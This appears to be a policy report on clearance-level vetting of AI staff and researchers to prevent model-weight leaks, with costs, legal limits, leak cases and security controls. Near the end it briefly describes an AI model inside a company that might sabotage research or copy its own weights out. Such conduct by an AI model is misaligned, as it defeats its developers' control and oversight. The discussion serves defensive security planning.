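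Khawam and Schnabel propose a way to keep foreign staff while addressing the risk. They start from the technology control plan, a written set of procedures that chip makers, aerospace companies and universities already use to decide which employees may see export-controlled technology. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: commitment from managers, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and regular self-checks.

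An AI company would need to change the information security part. In an aerospace firm, a log of who opened which drawing may be enough. But an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a stored file, for instance when an employee tests whether it can help design a weapon. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want companies to record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

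They would match the depth of screening to the harm an employee could do:

| What the employee can do | Screening |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and a search of government restriction lists |
| Use unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber abilities | A review of foreign contacts and conduct |
| Move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, SEAD 4's guidelines adapted for a company, and continuous vetting |

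Khawam and Schnabel's proposal resembles the Sensitivity Levels but considers foreign staff more carefully. It follows a section of the arms export rules under which nationality alone does not rule a person out, and a reviewer looks for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing dealings with their officials or citizens, and business or financial ties. The section was written for foreign companies that already have permission to receive American defence equipment, so an American AI company would be borrowing its method.

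Such a review might have caught Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing secrets about Google's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China. Prosecutors said he had spent months in China raising money for a company there, and that a colleague had scanned his badge at the office to hide a later absence. A rule requiring employees to report foreign travel and outside business would have forced him to disclose the travel and fundraising or lie about them. Google could have checked some of what he reported against travel bookings and company registers.

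A review of contacts can easily turn into a test of nationality. Nearly everyone who grew up in China has parents, friends or former classmates there, and continuing contact with a country's citizens is a warning sign under the arms export rules. If reviewers treat a weekly call to a mother in Wuhan the same way as a consulting contract with a Chinese chip company, they will exclude most Chinese engineers. The method is fair only if reviewers ask what a contact could lead to, which takes skill and time.

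Even with a control plan, some work will need an export licence, and each application covers one person. Citizens of many friendly countries can use licence exceptions, but Chinese citizens have no comparable one, and the arms export rules set a policy of refusing licences for them. Khawam and Schnabel accept that companies may have to keep some Chinese employees away from tests that try to draw weapons information out of a model, but they would still let those employees use the model for other work.

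### What California law allows

Most leading AI companies are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act governs reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life. An employer that orders such a report from an outside firm must tell the employee in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission and offer a copy of the report.

Sharing the findings with the candidate suits an ordinary background check but not an inquiry into whether someone is working for a foreign intelligence service. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. He said a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate. A spy who read one would learn what the company knew.

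The law lets an investigative firm withhold the names of people it interviewed for the report, so a former colleague can speak fairly freely. A company can also conduct interviews with its own staff, as the top Sensitivity Levels would require, and so avoid the rules for outside firms. It may still have to give the employee copies of any public records it collects.

Other laws limit how closely a company could imitate a clearance investigation. California employers generally may not ask about arrests that did not lead to a conviction, while SEAD 4 lets adjudicators consider criminal conduct even if the person was not convicted. California also restricts credit checks by employers, but it exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, which should cover people who handle weights. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from giving polygraph tests.

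Khawam and Schnabel suggest two ways around the reporting law. The government could keep the sensitive findings and give the company only a recommendation about access, or Congress could override the state's procedures for a defined set of AI jobs. A secret recommendation would protect the investigation, but the employee would have no way to correct a mistake, such as being confused with someone of the same name. People refused a clearance can at least see much of the evidence and appeal. Congress could require similar rights for AI staff, with an independent reviewer who could see the evidence withheld from the employee.

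### Discrimination, lost talent and the case for security

A company that reserved its most sensitive jobs for citizens could break the law. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers from rejecting refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, executive order or government contract requires them to. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin, with an exception for jobs covered by a federal security programme. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claim that its export-compliance checks had placed unfair demands on non-citizens. An AI company that restricted jobs to citizens on its own initiative would face more legal risk than one that did so to follow a government rule.

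Losing talent can also harm security. In 1950 the United States withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, over alleged communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and became a founder of its missile programme. One case can't show how often this happens, but more recent evidence points the same way. Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities after a Justice Department campaign against Chinese espionage, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Many of them may never leave, and worried scientists may have been more likely to respond. Still, the survey suggests that scientists who have done nothing wrong notice how the government treats their colleagues.

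Supporters of tighter checks reply that foreign governments already exploit the industry's openness. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). A government can threaten an engineer's relatives in their home country, and even a loyal employee may give in. It is therefore reasonable to ask about foreign ties, and if a company refused to do so because it feared seeming prejudiced, the employee would have to face that pressure alone.

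This is a good argument for asking questions but a weaker one for excluding people by citizenship. Snowden, Teixeira and the other leakers with full clearances were Americans, so citizenship alone gives no assurance. Their cases don't show whether foreign staff are more dangerous, because the rules kept almost all foreigners from being cleared, which leaves too few for comparison.

Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called in April for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign AI workers. That would make more of them eligible for clearances and might give them a stronger reason to stay, but it would not remove their relatives from a foreign government's reach or shorten the investigation. The companies may also resist the clearance system's other requirements. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, suggested in Marketplace's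 *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026) that some of them might not want the kind of oversight that defence companies accept.

### Researchers abroad

Almost none of these routes would help a biologist in Nairobi who wants a copy of restricted weights. No American agency has a reason to sponsor her. A Limited Access Authorization would require a project involving American secrets, and the partnerships under the June memorandum are with companies. A technology control plan relies on an employer's control of the building, computers and logs, which the developer would not have in Nairobi.

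Export law does not fill this gap in vetting. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to send the unpublished weights of the largest models abroad. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Most specialised scientific models were far too small for the rule to cover anyway. Developers must still avoid dealing with people and organisations under American sanctions, and can check names against public lists. This check will identify a sanctioned laboratory, but it provides no information about a researcher who has never come to a government's attention.

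A developer could accept vetting by the researcher's own government, as the arms export rules do for employees of some foreign companies. A British engineer who already holds a clearance for defence work could offer it as evidence, but few academic biologists have one. The developer would also have to decide which governments to trust, because a clearance would give little assurance if the government that issued it wanted the weights.

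Britain also checks foreign academics through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme. Citizens of many countries need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they may study or do research in Britain on subjects that could help someone build advanced weapons. The certificate is free and gives no access to secrets. If the biologist moved from Nairobi to a laboratory in Edinburgh for such work, the British government would check her before she began. The scheme would not cover her if she stayed in Nairobi and asked an American developer for a model. The developer would have to vet her itself or let her use the model on a computer system it controlled.

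## Could clearance-level vetting of AI researchers be afforded?

A large AI company could pay for Top Secret investigations of its entire staff with less than two days of its personnel spending. The same investigations would take a large part of a university laboratory's budget. Keeping an engineer on full pay during an eight-month wait for access would cost the company far more than the investigation itself.

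### Three budgets

Companies don't publish how many people can move their weights. In 2024, Nevo put the number with access at leading companies in the hundreds, so I assume 300 here. A company might also vet its whole staff to protect its research techniques, which, as RAND notes, are harder to contain than weights. Anthropic, for example, had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

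The number of outside researchers is the least certain figure, because developers seldom disclose how many people they have approved. Meta said in July 2023 that it had received more than 100,000 requests for its first Llama model, a general-purpose system. A specialised scientific model would probably attract fewer, so this estimate uses 20,000.

DCSA charges $5,890 for a Tier 5 investigation and $83.40 a year for continuous vetting. DCSA takes orders only through agreements with other agencies, so AI companies could not buy vetting at these prices, but the prices are a good guide to what the work costs.

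| Group | People | Tier 5 investigations | Continuous vetting, per year | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who can move weights | 300 (assumed) | $1.8 million | $25,000 | $1.9 million |
| Staff of a large AI company | 5,300 (Anthropic) | $31.2 million | $442,000 | $33.4 million |
| Outside researchers | 20,000 (assumed) | $117.8 million | $1.7 million | $126.1 million |

These totals don't include people who join later. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and has since grown by roughly 208 people a month. If that growth continued, investigating the new employees would cost about $14.7 million a year.

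The third budget could be wrong by a factor of ten. The investigations would cost $11.8 million for 2,000 outside researchers and $589 million for 100,000. DCSA also charges an extra $990 when a case needs checks abroad, which could add $19.8 million for a group of 20,000.

### What the payers can spend

EconoTimes reported that Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel and $8.945 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Investigating all 5,300 employees would cost about 1 percent of that personnel spending. Investigating 300 would cost about as much as 50 minutes of computing at the same half-year's rate. Mowshowitz (2026) put the company's funds on hand at $131 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

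Smaller companies could also afford the fees. A start-up with 50 employees and a budget of $10 million a year would pay $294,500 to have all of them investigated, or about 3 percent of its budget.

Universities and non-profits would find these investigations much harder to afford. A biology laboratory with ten researchers and a grant of $250,000 a year would spend $58,900, nearly a quarter of its annual grant, if all ten needed a Tier 5 investigation. A non-profit that spent $5 million a year and shared a model with 2,000 researchers would need more than twice its annual budget to investigate them all.

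### The cost of waiting

A contractor's employee waits an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs. The cost of such a wait to an AI company would depend partly on pay. Anthropic's personnel spending comes to about $1.19 million a year for each of its 5,300 employees, and the true average was probably higher because the company was smaller in the first half of the year.

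Much of that is stock, however. Stock-based pay accounted for $1.9 billion of the rise in personnel spending from the previous year, and cash pay for $510 million. Total cash pay must therefore have been at least $510 million, and at most $510 million plus all of the previous year's personnel spending. That is roughly $190,000 to $400,000 per person a year. The table uses $300,000, near the middle of that range, to show the cost of one engineer who can do no useful work while waiting.

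| Arrangement | Days idle | Cash pay only | Including stock and other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start after the final decision | 243 | $200,000 | $790,000 |
| Apply 60 days before the job starts | 183 | $150,000 | $596,000 |
| Final decision within the government's 75-day target | 75 | $62,000 | $244,000 |
| Start after a preliminary decision | 24 | $20,000 | $78,000 |

In the first case, the engineer's cash pay alone is 34 times the price of the investigation. DCSA sells a priority service for an extra $471. This would pay for itself if it saved a single day, but it would not shorten the wait for adjudication.

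Letting the engineer start after a preliminary decision would save the company the most money, $180,000. DCSA doesn't charge for the quick record checks behind that decision. But the engineer would then have access for about seven months before the full process ended, so the company would be accepting much of the risk that it had ordered the investigation to reduce. Jareh Dalke had worked at the NSA for less than a month when he took secrets.

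Applying early is safer. A company can nominate an engineer it already employs, keep them in their current job during the investigation, and grant access to the weights only after it ends. The engineer does useful work in the meantime, so the delay does little harm as long as managers can predict eight months ahead whom they will need. New employees can also start on work that doesn't involve weights.

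This approach fails if every job requires a clearance. At Anthropic's recent rate of growth, about 1,660 new employees, nearly a third of its present staff, would be waiting for clearance at any one time. Their cash pay would be about $500 million a year, compared with $14.7 million for their investigations. The company would be more likely to slow its hiring than to pay so many people to wait, and its research would suffer.

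### Whether there are enough investigators

DCSA had 121,000 investigations pending in the June quarter of 2026. The next table compares each group with that queue and with the $1.85 billion that DCSA expected to collect from customers in fiscal 2026. The last column applies a rate of about 4.5 new actionable alerts a year for every hundred people in continuous vetting, which Jones calculated from government figures.

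| Group | Added cases as a share of DCSA's queue | Fees as a share of DCSA's yearly income | New alerts each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 people who can move weights | 0.2% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 5,300 company staff | 4.4% | 1.7% | 240 |
| 20,000 outside researchers | 17% | 6.4% | 900 |

The first group would add little to DCSA's workload, and DCSA could probably absorb the second. The third would be a strain. The queue had just grown by about 20,000 cases, from the 100,696 that the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gave for the previous quarter. The council called that increase "concerning" and warned that it could slow investigations. Another 20,000 cases would be a heavier burden because they would all be Tier 5, and judging by price, one Tier 5 case takes as much work as 13 Tier 3 cases.

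DCSA (2025) reported having about 15,000 federal and contract staff. If 20,000 investigations needed staff in proportion to their share of DCSA's income, they would occupy about 950 people for a year. The real number may be lower, since many of the 15,000 work on other things, such as counterintelligence and training. The government could hire and train that many people, but not quickly. Its investigation backlog kept growing for about four years after it lost USIS.

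The AI tools that DiMolfetta described may speed up the record searches, but they do not replace Tier 5's interviews.

Vetting researchers who have never lived in the United States is a harder problem. DCSA set its $990 foreign-check fee for applicants who are nearly all American citizens. The fee would probably not cover an investigation of someone whose neighbours, employers and court records are all in another country.

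### What private investigators would charge

A company that can't order a Tier 5 investigation could hire a private firm. Ordinary employment checks, which mostly search databases, often cost less than $100, but they leave out the interviews that make Tier 5 expensive. Firms that investigate more deeply usually quote a price for each case, so there is no standard private price to compare with DCSA's.

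If a private investigator charged $150 an hour and spent 40 hours on interviews, records and a written report, the check would cost $6,000, about the same as Tier 5. The rate and the hours are assumptions, and travel or a difficult history could raise the cost considerably. The check would also be weaker than Tier 5 because the investigator would lack the government's own files.

If private vetting cost three times as much as DCSA's, the company would pay $5.3 million to vet 300 people or $94 million to vet 5,300. The larger sum is still less than Anthropic spends on personnel in a week. Vetting 20,000 outside researchers would cost $353 million. An error in the price therefore makes little difference to a rich company's decision but a large difference to anyone else's.

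### What the fees leave out

The draft SL5 standard gives an idea of the other expenses, although Thiergart and colleagues put no prices on them. People could reach protected systems only from rooms built to an adapted version of the government's rules for its most secret material. Such a room needs:

- soundproof walls and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows
- shielding against radio signals and wired connections for all equipment
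- a double set of interlocking doors at each entrance
- alarms that bring guards within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the material.

If 300 people each needed 150 square feet, and this kind of construction added $500 a square foot, the building work would cost $22.5 million. These figures are also assumptions, but even at half the price, the rooms would cost several times as much as the investigations.

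The rule that two authorised people must always be present would also be expensive. Keeping one extra person in a room day and night takes about five employees, which at Anthropic's average personnel cost is roughly $6 million a year per room. That is more than three times the one-off cost of investigating all 300 people. A company could save most of this by closing the room at night.

Custodians of the weights would be rescreened every 13 months. At DCSA's price of $3,230 for a Tier 5 reinvestigation, repeat checks for 300 people would cost about $900,000 a year. The company would also need its own staff to follow up on alerts.

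Some of this spending has already begun. OpenAI keeps its public and private meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. These companies would be adding clearance-level vetting to security departments they already have.

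If the company refused 5 percent of the 300, it would also have to pay to replace 15 people. If a recruiter charged a quarter of a $300,000 salary for each, finding them would cost about $1.1 million, and each replacement would then have to wait to be vetted. Other candidates would never apply. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified people have given up on government jobs because of the vetting, and an AI researcher with several offers can easily choose an employer that asks fewer questions.

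The company would also have to protect its vetting files. Their loss is hard to budget for because most of the harm falls on the people described in them. The settlement over the 2015 theft of government vetting records came to about $3 per victim.

### Who would pay for outside researchers

Researchers or their institutions could pay, but then access would depend partly on wealth. A large American university could pay $5,890 to have a professor investigated more easily than a small institute in Kenya could pay for one of its researchers, though the professor might be no more trustworthy than the researcher. Many researchers would instead use a model that anyone can download, even if it were less useful.

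A rich developer could afford to vet the whole group. Vetting 20,000 people would cost $118 million, less than Anthropic spends on computing in two and a half days. But a developer that gives weights away for non-commercial research earns nothing directly from the recipients, so it has little reason to spend thousands of dollars on each one. Refusing most requests or offering supervised access on its own servers would be cheaper.

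Research funders could pay for vetting through project grants, as they do for equipment. That would help scientists who already have grants, but not students or independent researchers, and it would leave less money for other research.

Governments have the strongest reason to pay for vetting, since the public would suffer most of the harm from a leaked biological model. No public plan would have them do so. The vetting help in the June memorandum is for AI companies, according to Just Security, and Nevo's proposed national programme would develop personnel security for the same industry.

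Whoever paid for the vetting would save money if developers shared the results. If 20,000 researchers each wanted access to models from three developers, and every developer ran its own check, the total cost would rise from $118 million to $353 million. Federal agencies avoid duplicate checks by accepting one another's decisions, and DCSA charges nothing for a straightforward transfer. AI developers would need a body that they all trusted to hold the decisions.

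Investigating fewer people would also save money. If only 500 of the 20,000 needed their own copy of the weights and the rest could work on a controlled system, the investigations would cost $2.9 million.

The government also sells a much lighter check on foreigners. DCSA charges $96 to screen a foreign student who comes for American military training, including an analysis of biometric data such as fingerprints, and $79 for a follow-up review after 90 days. Screening 20,000 researchers once at $96 each would cost $1.9 million. This would be a stronger check than collecting names and email addresses on a form, but weaker than clearance-level vetting, because nobody interviews the person's colleagues. DCSA offers it only to government customers.

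### Is money the obstacle?

Eligibility and delay, not money, are the obstacles to Tier 5 investigations of the 300 people who can move weights. If the government waived the fee, a leading company would save $1.8 million, but it would still need an agency to sponsor the investigations, the non-citizens would still be ineligible, and the others would still wait about eight months. If the government instead kept the fee but accepted all nationalities and answered within a week, the company could have all 300 investigated for less than it spends on an hour of computing.

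DiMolfetta reported a hiring queue at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency even though the agency can sponsor its own applicants and pay for their investigations, which supports that conclusion.

Vetting all 5,300 employees is also affordable, but it is harder to justify. It would add about $29 million in fees to the cost of vetting the 300, and far more in idle time if new employees could not start work until they were cleared. The company would mostly be checking people who never touch the weights. That might be worthwhile to protect research techniques, but if the aim is to protect the weights, the company would do better to spend the money on secure rooms and closer supervision of the people with access.

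Vetting outside researchers is hard to fund because nobody has both the money and a strong enough reason to spend it. Even if investigations were free, few investigators could do the work in the countries where many of the applicants live. A developer could reasonably pay to vet a few hundred recipients in depth, but for tens of thousands it could afford little more than a check of identity and records.

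## Would clearance-level vetting keep AI weights from leaking?

Clearance-level vetting would lower the chance that AI weights leak, but probably not to a level a careful developer would accept. It would help least with copies that outside researchers keep on their own machines. Both well-known leaks so far began when a developer gave weights to outsiders. In the three cases below, employers or prosecutors accused AI company employees of taking or trying to take secrets, but none of the cases is known to have involved weights.

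### Five cases

Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but too many people already had the files for this to contain the leak. Nobody has publicly identified who posted the link.

The person who leaked Llama may have had no debts, crimes or foreign ties for a clearance investigation to find. Vetting could still have prevented the leak by delaying researchers' access to the model. Contractors' employees now wait about eight months for a Top Secret clearance. At that pace, researchers who applied in February would still have been waiting for Llama when Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2, a better model, less than five months after releasing the first.

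In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model to Hugging Face that answered questions much as Mistral's best model did. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model. Mistral could have investigated all its own engineers and still not have vetted that person. It would have had to vet its customers' staff too, and some customers would have gone to another supplier.

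Linwei Ding is the only person in these five cases convicted by a jury. According to prosecutors quoted in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Ding joined Google in May 2019 and began stealing files three years later, when a young Chinese technology company was trying to hire him. The charges did not concern model weights. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal account over about a year. He downloaded them to a personal computer less than two weeks before resigning.

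The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August 2026 the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew the thefts would help it. The judge upheld the trade-secret counts but called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

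The clearance rules would have excluded Ding immediately because he was a Chinese citizen. An American with the same history would probably have passed, because the job offer that prosecutors linked to the thefts came three years after Google hired Ding. He uploaded files to a personal account for a year, and software that detected those uploads would have had a better chance of stopping him than vetting would.

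xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer in August 2025. It alleged that the engineer had accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and copied confidential files about its Grok models. The reported allegations concerned trade secrets and did not specify weights. If they are true, a clearance investigation would have had little to find, since selling shares and moving to a rival are both common in the industry. Closer monitoring of people who are about to leave would have been more useful.

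The OpenAI case concerns conversations. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026, staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. OpenAI said its own AI models helped it trace the device to an employee. The FBI says a newly installed camera then filmed the employee, an engineer named Abdulrahman Alfozan, checking behind the television. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

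Prosecutors have since also alleged that Alfozan uploaded files to the storage service Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. They also cited contact with a member of the Saudi royal family and a one-way ticket for Alfozan's family that a Saudi official had paid for, according to Kanchwala, in *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Office Allegedly Had Saudi Backing*.

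However, Alfozan is charged only with intercepting conversations. In November a judge ordered his release on bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). In court filings, the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked for Saudi Arabia, while prosecutors objected that their investigation was still open (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

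The citizenship rule would have excluded Alfozan too. A Tier 5 investigator would ask a citizen about foreign ties like those prosecutors describe, and an adjudicator might well refuse a clearance because of them. It is unclear whether Alfozan had any such ties when OpenAI hired him.

| Case | Did weights leak? | Would a clearance investigation have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 2023 | Yes | Probably only by delaying the release |
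| Mistral, 2024 | Yes, a compressed copy | Not unless it covered the customer's staff, and perhaps not then |
| Ding, 2022 to 2023 | No sign of it | Only through the citizenship rule |
| xAI's former engineer, 2025 (alleged) | No public allegation of it | Probably not |
| OpenAI recording, 2026 (alleged) | OpenAI saw no sign of it | Through the citizenship rule, or possibly through questions about foreign ties |

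Five publicised cases can't show how often weights leak, because someone who quietly copied a model for a foreign state might never appear among them. But the employee cases concern know-how, which is also valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A spy who learns those methods could save a rival years of work, so spies may go after a company's methods if it secures its weights.

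### The chance of at least one leak

Nevo's example in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris gave each of 50 employees a fixed chance of ever stealing the weights. A yearly risk is more useful because a company can then estimate how the chance of theft changes as its staff grows or a model stays secret for longer.

Let p be the chance that one person with access leaks the weights in a given year. That person gets through the year without leaking with probability 1 − p. If people act independently and the risk stays the same, N people all get through t years with probability (1 − p)^(N·t). The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

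1 − (1 − p)^(N·t)

For 1,000 people over five years, N·t is 5,000. The table shows the result for that group, for the 300 people assumed earlier to have access at a leading company, and for 20,000 outside researchers.

| Yearly risk per person | 300 people, five years | 1,000 people, five years | 20,000 people, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.15% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| One in 100,000 | 1.5% | 5% | 63% |
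| One in 10,000 | 14% | 39% | Over 99.9% |

When the answer is small, it is close to N × t × p, so halving the number of people lowers it about as much as halving the risk each one poses.

Nobody knows which row applies to AI companies. At the rate of known spying among cleared Americans, very roughly one person in two million a year, 1,000 people would have a 0.25 percent chance of a leak over five years. At the rate of suspected leaks reported by agencies, about one a year for every 40,000 clearance holders, the chance would be about 12 percent. Nevo gave an example with a 2 percent chance of theft per employee, and thought even that was too optimistic. Spread over a 20-year career, 2 percent is a yearly risk of one in 1,000, which would make a leak from 1,000 people within five years more than 99 percent likely.

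The public record is some evidence against such a high figure. If leading companies had given 1,000 people access for three years, and each person had a one in 1,000 yearly risk of stealing the weights, there would have been about three thefts on average and a 95 percent chance of at least one. No theft by an employee of a leading developer has become public. However, a theft for a foreign state could easily stay secret, and the value of the weights has risen quickly.

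A developer can also turn the formula round and ask how trustworthy people would have to be. To keep the five-year chance of a leak below 10 percent, the yearly risk per person could be no higher than:

- one in 14,000 for 300 people
- one in 47,000 for 1,000 people
- one in 950,000 for 20,000 people.

Developers check the 20,000 outside researchers less than the 300 employees, even though each researcher would have to be about 67 times less likely to leak than each employee for the two groups to pose the same total risk.

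### Why recruitment by states could raise the risk

The rate for cleared people comes from a workforce of about four million, and foreign intelligence services never approached most of them. A service targeting an AI company could concentrate on a few hundred people. Constantin cites the chief executive of the intelligence firm Strider, who said spies target big technology companies "in the same way" they target countries.

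Suppose a foreign service approaches ten of the 300 people each year, and one approach in 200 succeeds. Over five years it makes 50 approaches, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22 percent. The average yearly risk per person is one in 6,000, more than 300 times the rate for known spies.

Shortening the access list, the usual remedy, would help less in this example. If the company cut the list to 30 people, the service could still approach ten of them a year, and the chance would remain 22 percent. The company would gain mainly because it could warn and support 30 people much more closely than 300.

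Vetting could help by keeping out people who are easy to bribe or blackmail. It can do much less to stop an honest employee from leaking the weights if secret police threaten the employee's parents three years after the vetting.

### When people do not act independently

The formula assumes that each person's chance of leaking is independent of the others', but one recruiter may win over several colleagues. In *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*, the US Department of Justice accused two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, of passing users' private information to Saudi representatives. The users included dissidents and critics of the Saudi government, according to the department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022. Alzabarah had left the country and has not stood trial.

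Colleagues can also share a motive to leak. A mass dismissal, a bitter dispute over safety or a contract with an unpopular government could anger hundreds of them at once.

Shared motives don't always make a leak more likely. Suppose each of 1,000 people has a yearly risk of one in 10,000. If they act independently, the chance of a leak in any year is 9.5 percent. Now suppose the average risk is the same, but all of it falls in one crisis year in ten, when each person's risk is one in 1,000. The chance of a leak is zero in nine years and 63 percent in the tenth, an average of 6.3 percent. Assuming independence overstates the average here but badly understates the risk during the crisis. A check every five years would probably miss the crisis.

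### How weights differ from classified documents

| | Classified documents | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A few kilobytes for a page of text | About two gigabytes for a model with a billion weights, and terabytes for the largest models |
| Copies | Millions of different documents, many on networks that thousands of people use | One model, with a copy in each data centre that runs it |
| Harm from one loss | Usually limited to what that document reveals | The whole model, permanently |
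| Longest US prison term for one count | Ten years for most leaks of defence information, and life or even death for giving it to a foreign state | Ten years for stealing trade secrets, and 15 for economic espionage |
| Theft by outside hackers | Possible | Possible |

Model weights are harder to steal because the files are large, but a thief can compress them, as whoever leaked Mistral's model did. Storing each weight in four bits instead of the usual 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size and usually does little harm to the model's performance.

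A secret document often loses its value when plans change or an agency replaces a code. Model weights also age as newer models overtake them, but Nevo argued that this reduces only some of the dangers of theft. An old model is worth less in a competition between countries, though a thief might still gain years. A stolen model that someone could use to do something terrible is no safer when the company has a better one a few months later.

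Prosecutors would find it harder to punish someone who published weights on principle than someone who leaked classified information, though the penalties for an ordinary leak look similar on paper. The trade-secrets law covers people who intend to convert a secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and a researcher who gave a model away might deny intending that. A model that a developer has shared with thousands of people may not count as a secret. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit, which they failed to do in Ding's case. If the researcher lives abroad, the developer may have little more than a claim for breach of contract.

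### Thefts that vetting does not touch

Hackers can steal weights without help from a disloyal employee. Nevo described the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019 and which investigators blamed on Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers tampered with one supplier's software updates, which 18,000 organisations installed. They then chose more than 200 valuable targets, including the Pentagon, and had about 14 months of undetected access. The Pentagon had investigated its staff as thoroughly as any employer does, but those investigations did not stop its computers from installing the update.

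Loyal people can also let an attacker in by mistake. Nevo mentioned a charging cable, sold for $180, that hides a small device that can receive instructions by radio. If an attacker leaves one on an office shelf, an engineer with a flawless record may plug it in.

Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft SL5 standard for attacks on a far larger scale, with the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They also list a distinct form of insider threat, an AI model that works inside the company and might try to sabotage research or copy its own weights to an outside computer. Investigators cannot interview such a model, and the first draft has no measures aimed specifically at it, though Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against foreign states to help.

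Suppose a company faces a 20 percent chance over five years that hackers will steal its weights, and an independent 5 percent chance that an insider will. The total chance of theft is 1 − 0.80 × 0.95, or 24 percent. Perfect vetting would reduce it only to 20 percent. If the two figures were swapped, perfect vetting would cut the total from 24 percent to 5 percent. Vetting is therefore more valuable when the company's other security makes hacking harder.

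### Limits on what a trusted person can do

Other safeguards are meant to limit the harm done by the trusted people who turn out to be untrustworthy. Thiergart and colleagues' draft combines several of them.

The two-person rule requires a second authorised person to approve any sensitive action, such as moving weights to another system. A company can enforce it by splitting a cryptographic key in two, so that neither person can unlock the weights alone. The rule is powerful if employees who turn against the company do so independently. Among 300 employees who each have a one in 10,000 yearly risk of turning, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 3 percent. The chance that at least two do is about 0.04 percent, even though the 300 can form 44,850 pairs.

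That advantage shrinks if colleagues can recruit one another. If a disloyal employee finds a willing partner one time in ten, the chance rises to 0.3 percent, still a tenth of the risk without the rule. The US government's catalogue of security controls suggests rotating the people who give approval, so that a thief can't choose an accomplice to approve the request. The rule also fails if the second person approves requests without reading them, as busy people often do.

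A weight enclave is an isolated group of computers that holds the weights and as little software as possible. In the draft standard, it sits inside a larger network with no connection to the internet. Engineers can't type commands freely inside the enclave. They write a program elsewhere, and it runs on the weights only after it passes tests and receives a digital signature. Most experiments take place outside the enclave, where engineers have more freedom.

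Enclaves depend partly on hardware that doesn't yet do everything the draft requires. Makers of today's AI chips do not promise protection against physical tampering. A thief might also get data out by combining several permitted operations that are each harmless on their own.

The draft calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave, so that even a hacker or engineer who controls every computer inside can't send the weights out quickly. Anything too large for the connection must travel on encrypted drives. This could be expensive for companies that train one model across several sites, because those sites exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training might become infeasible.

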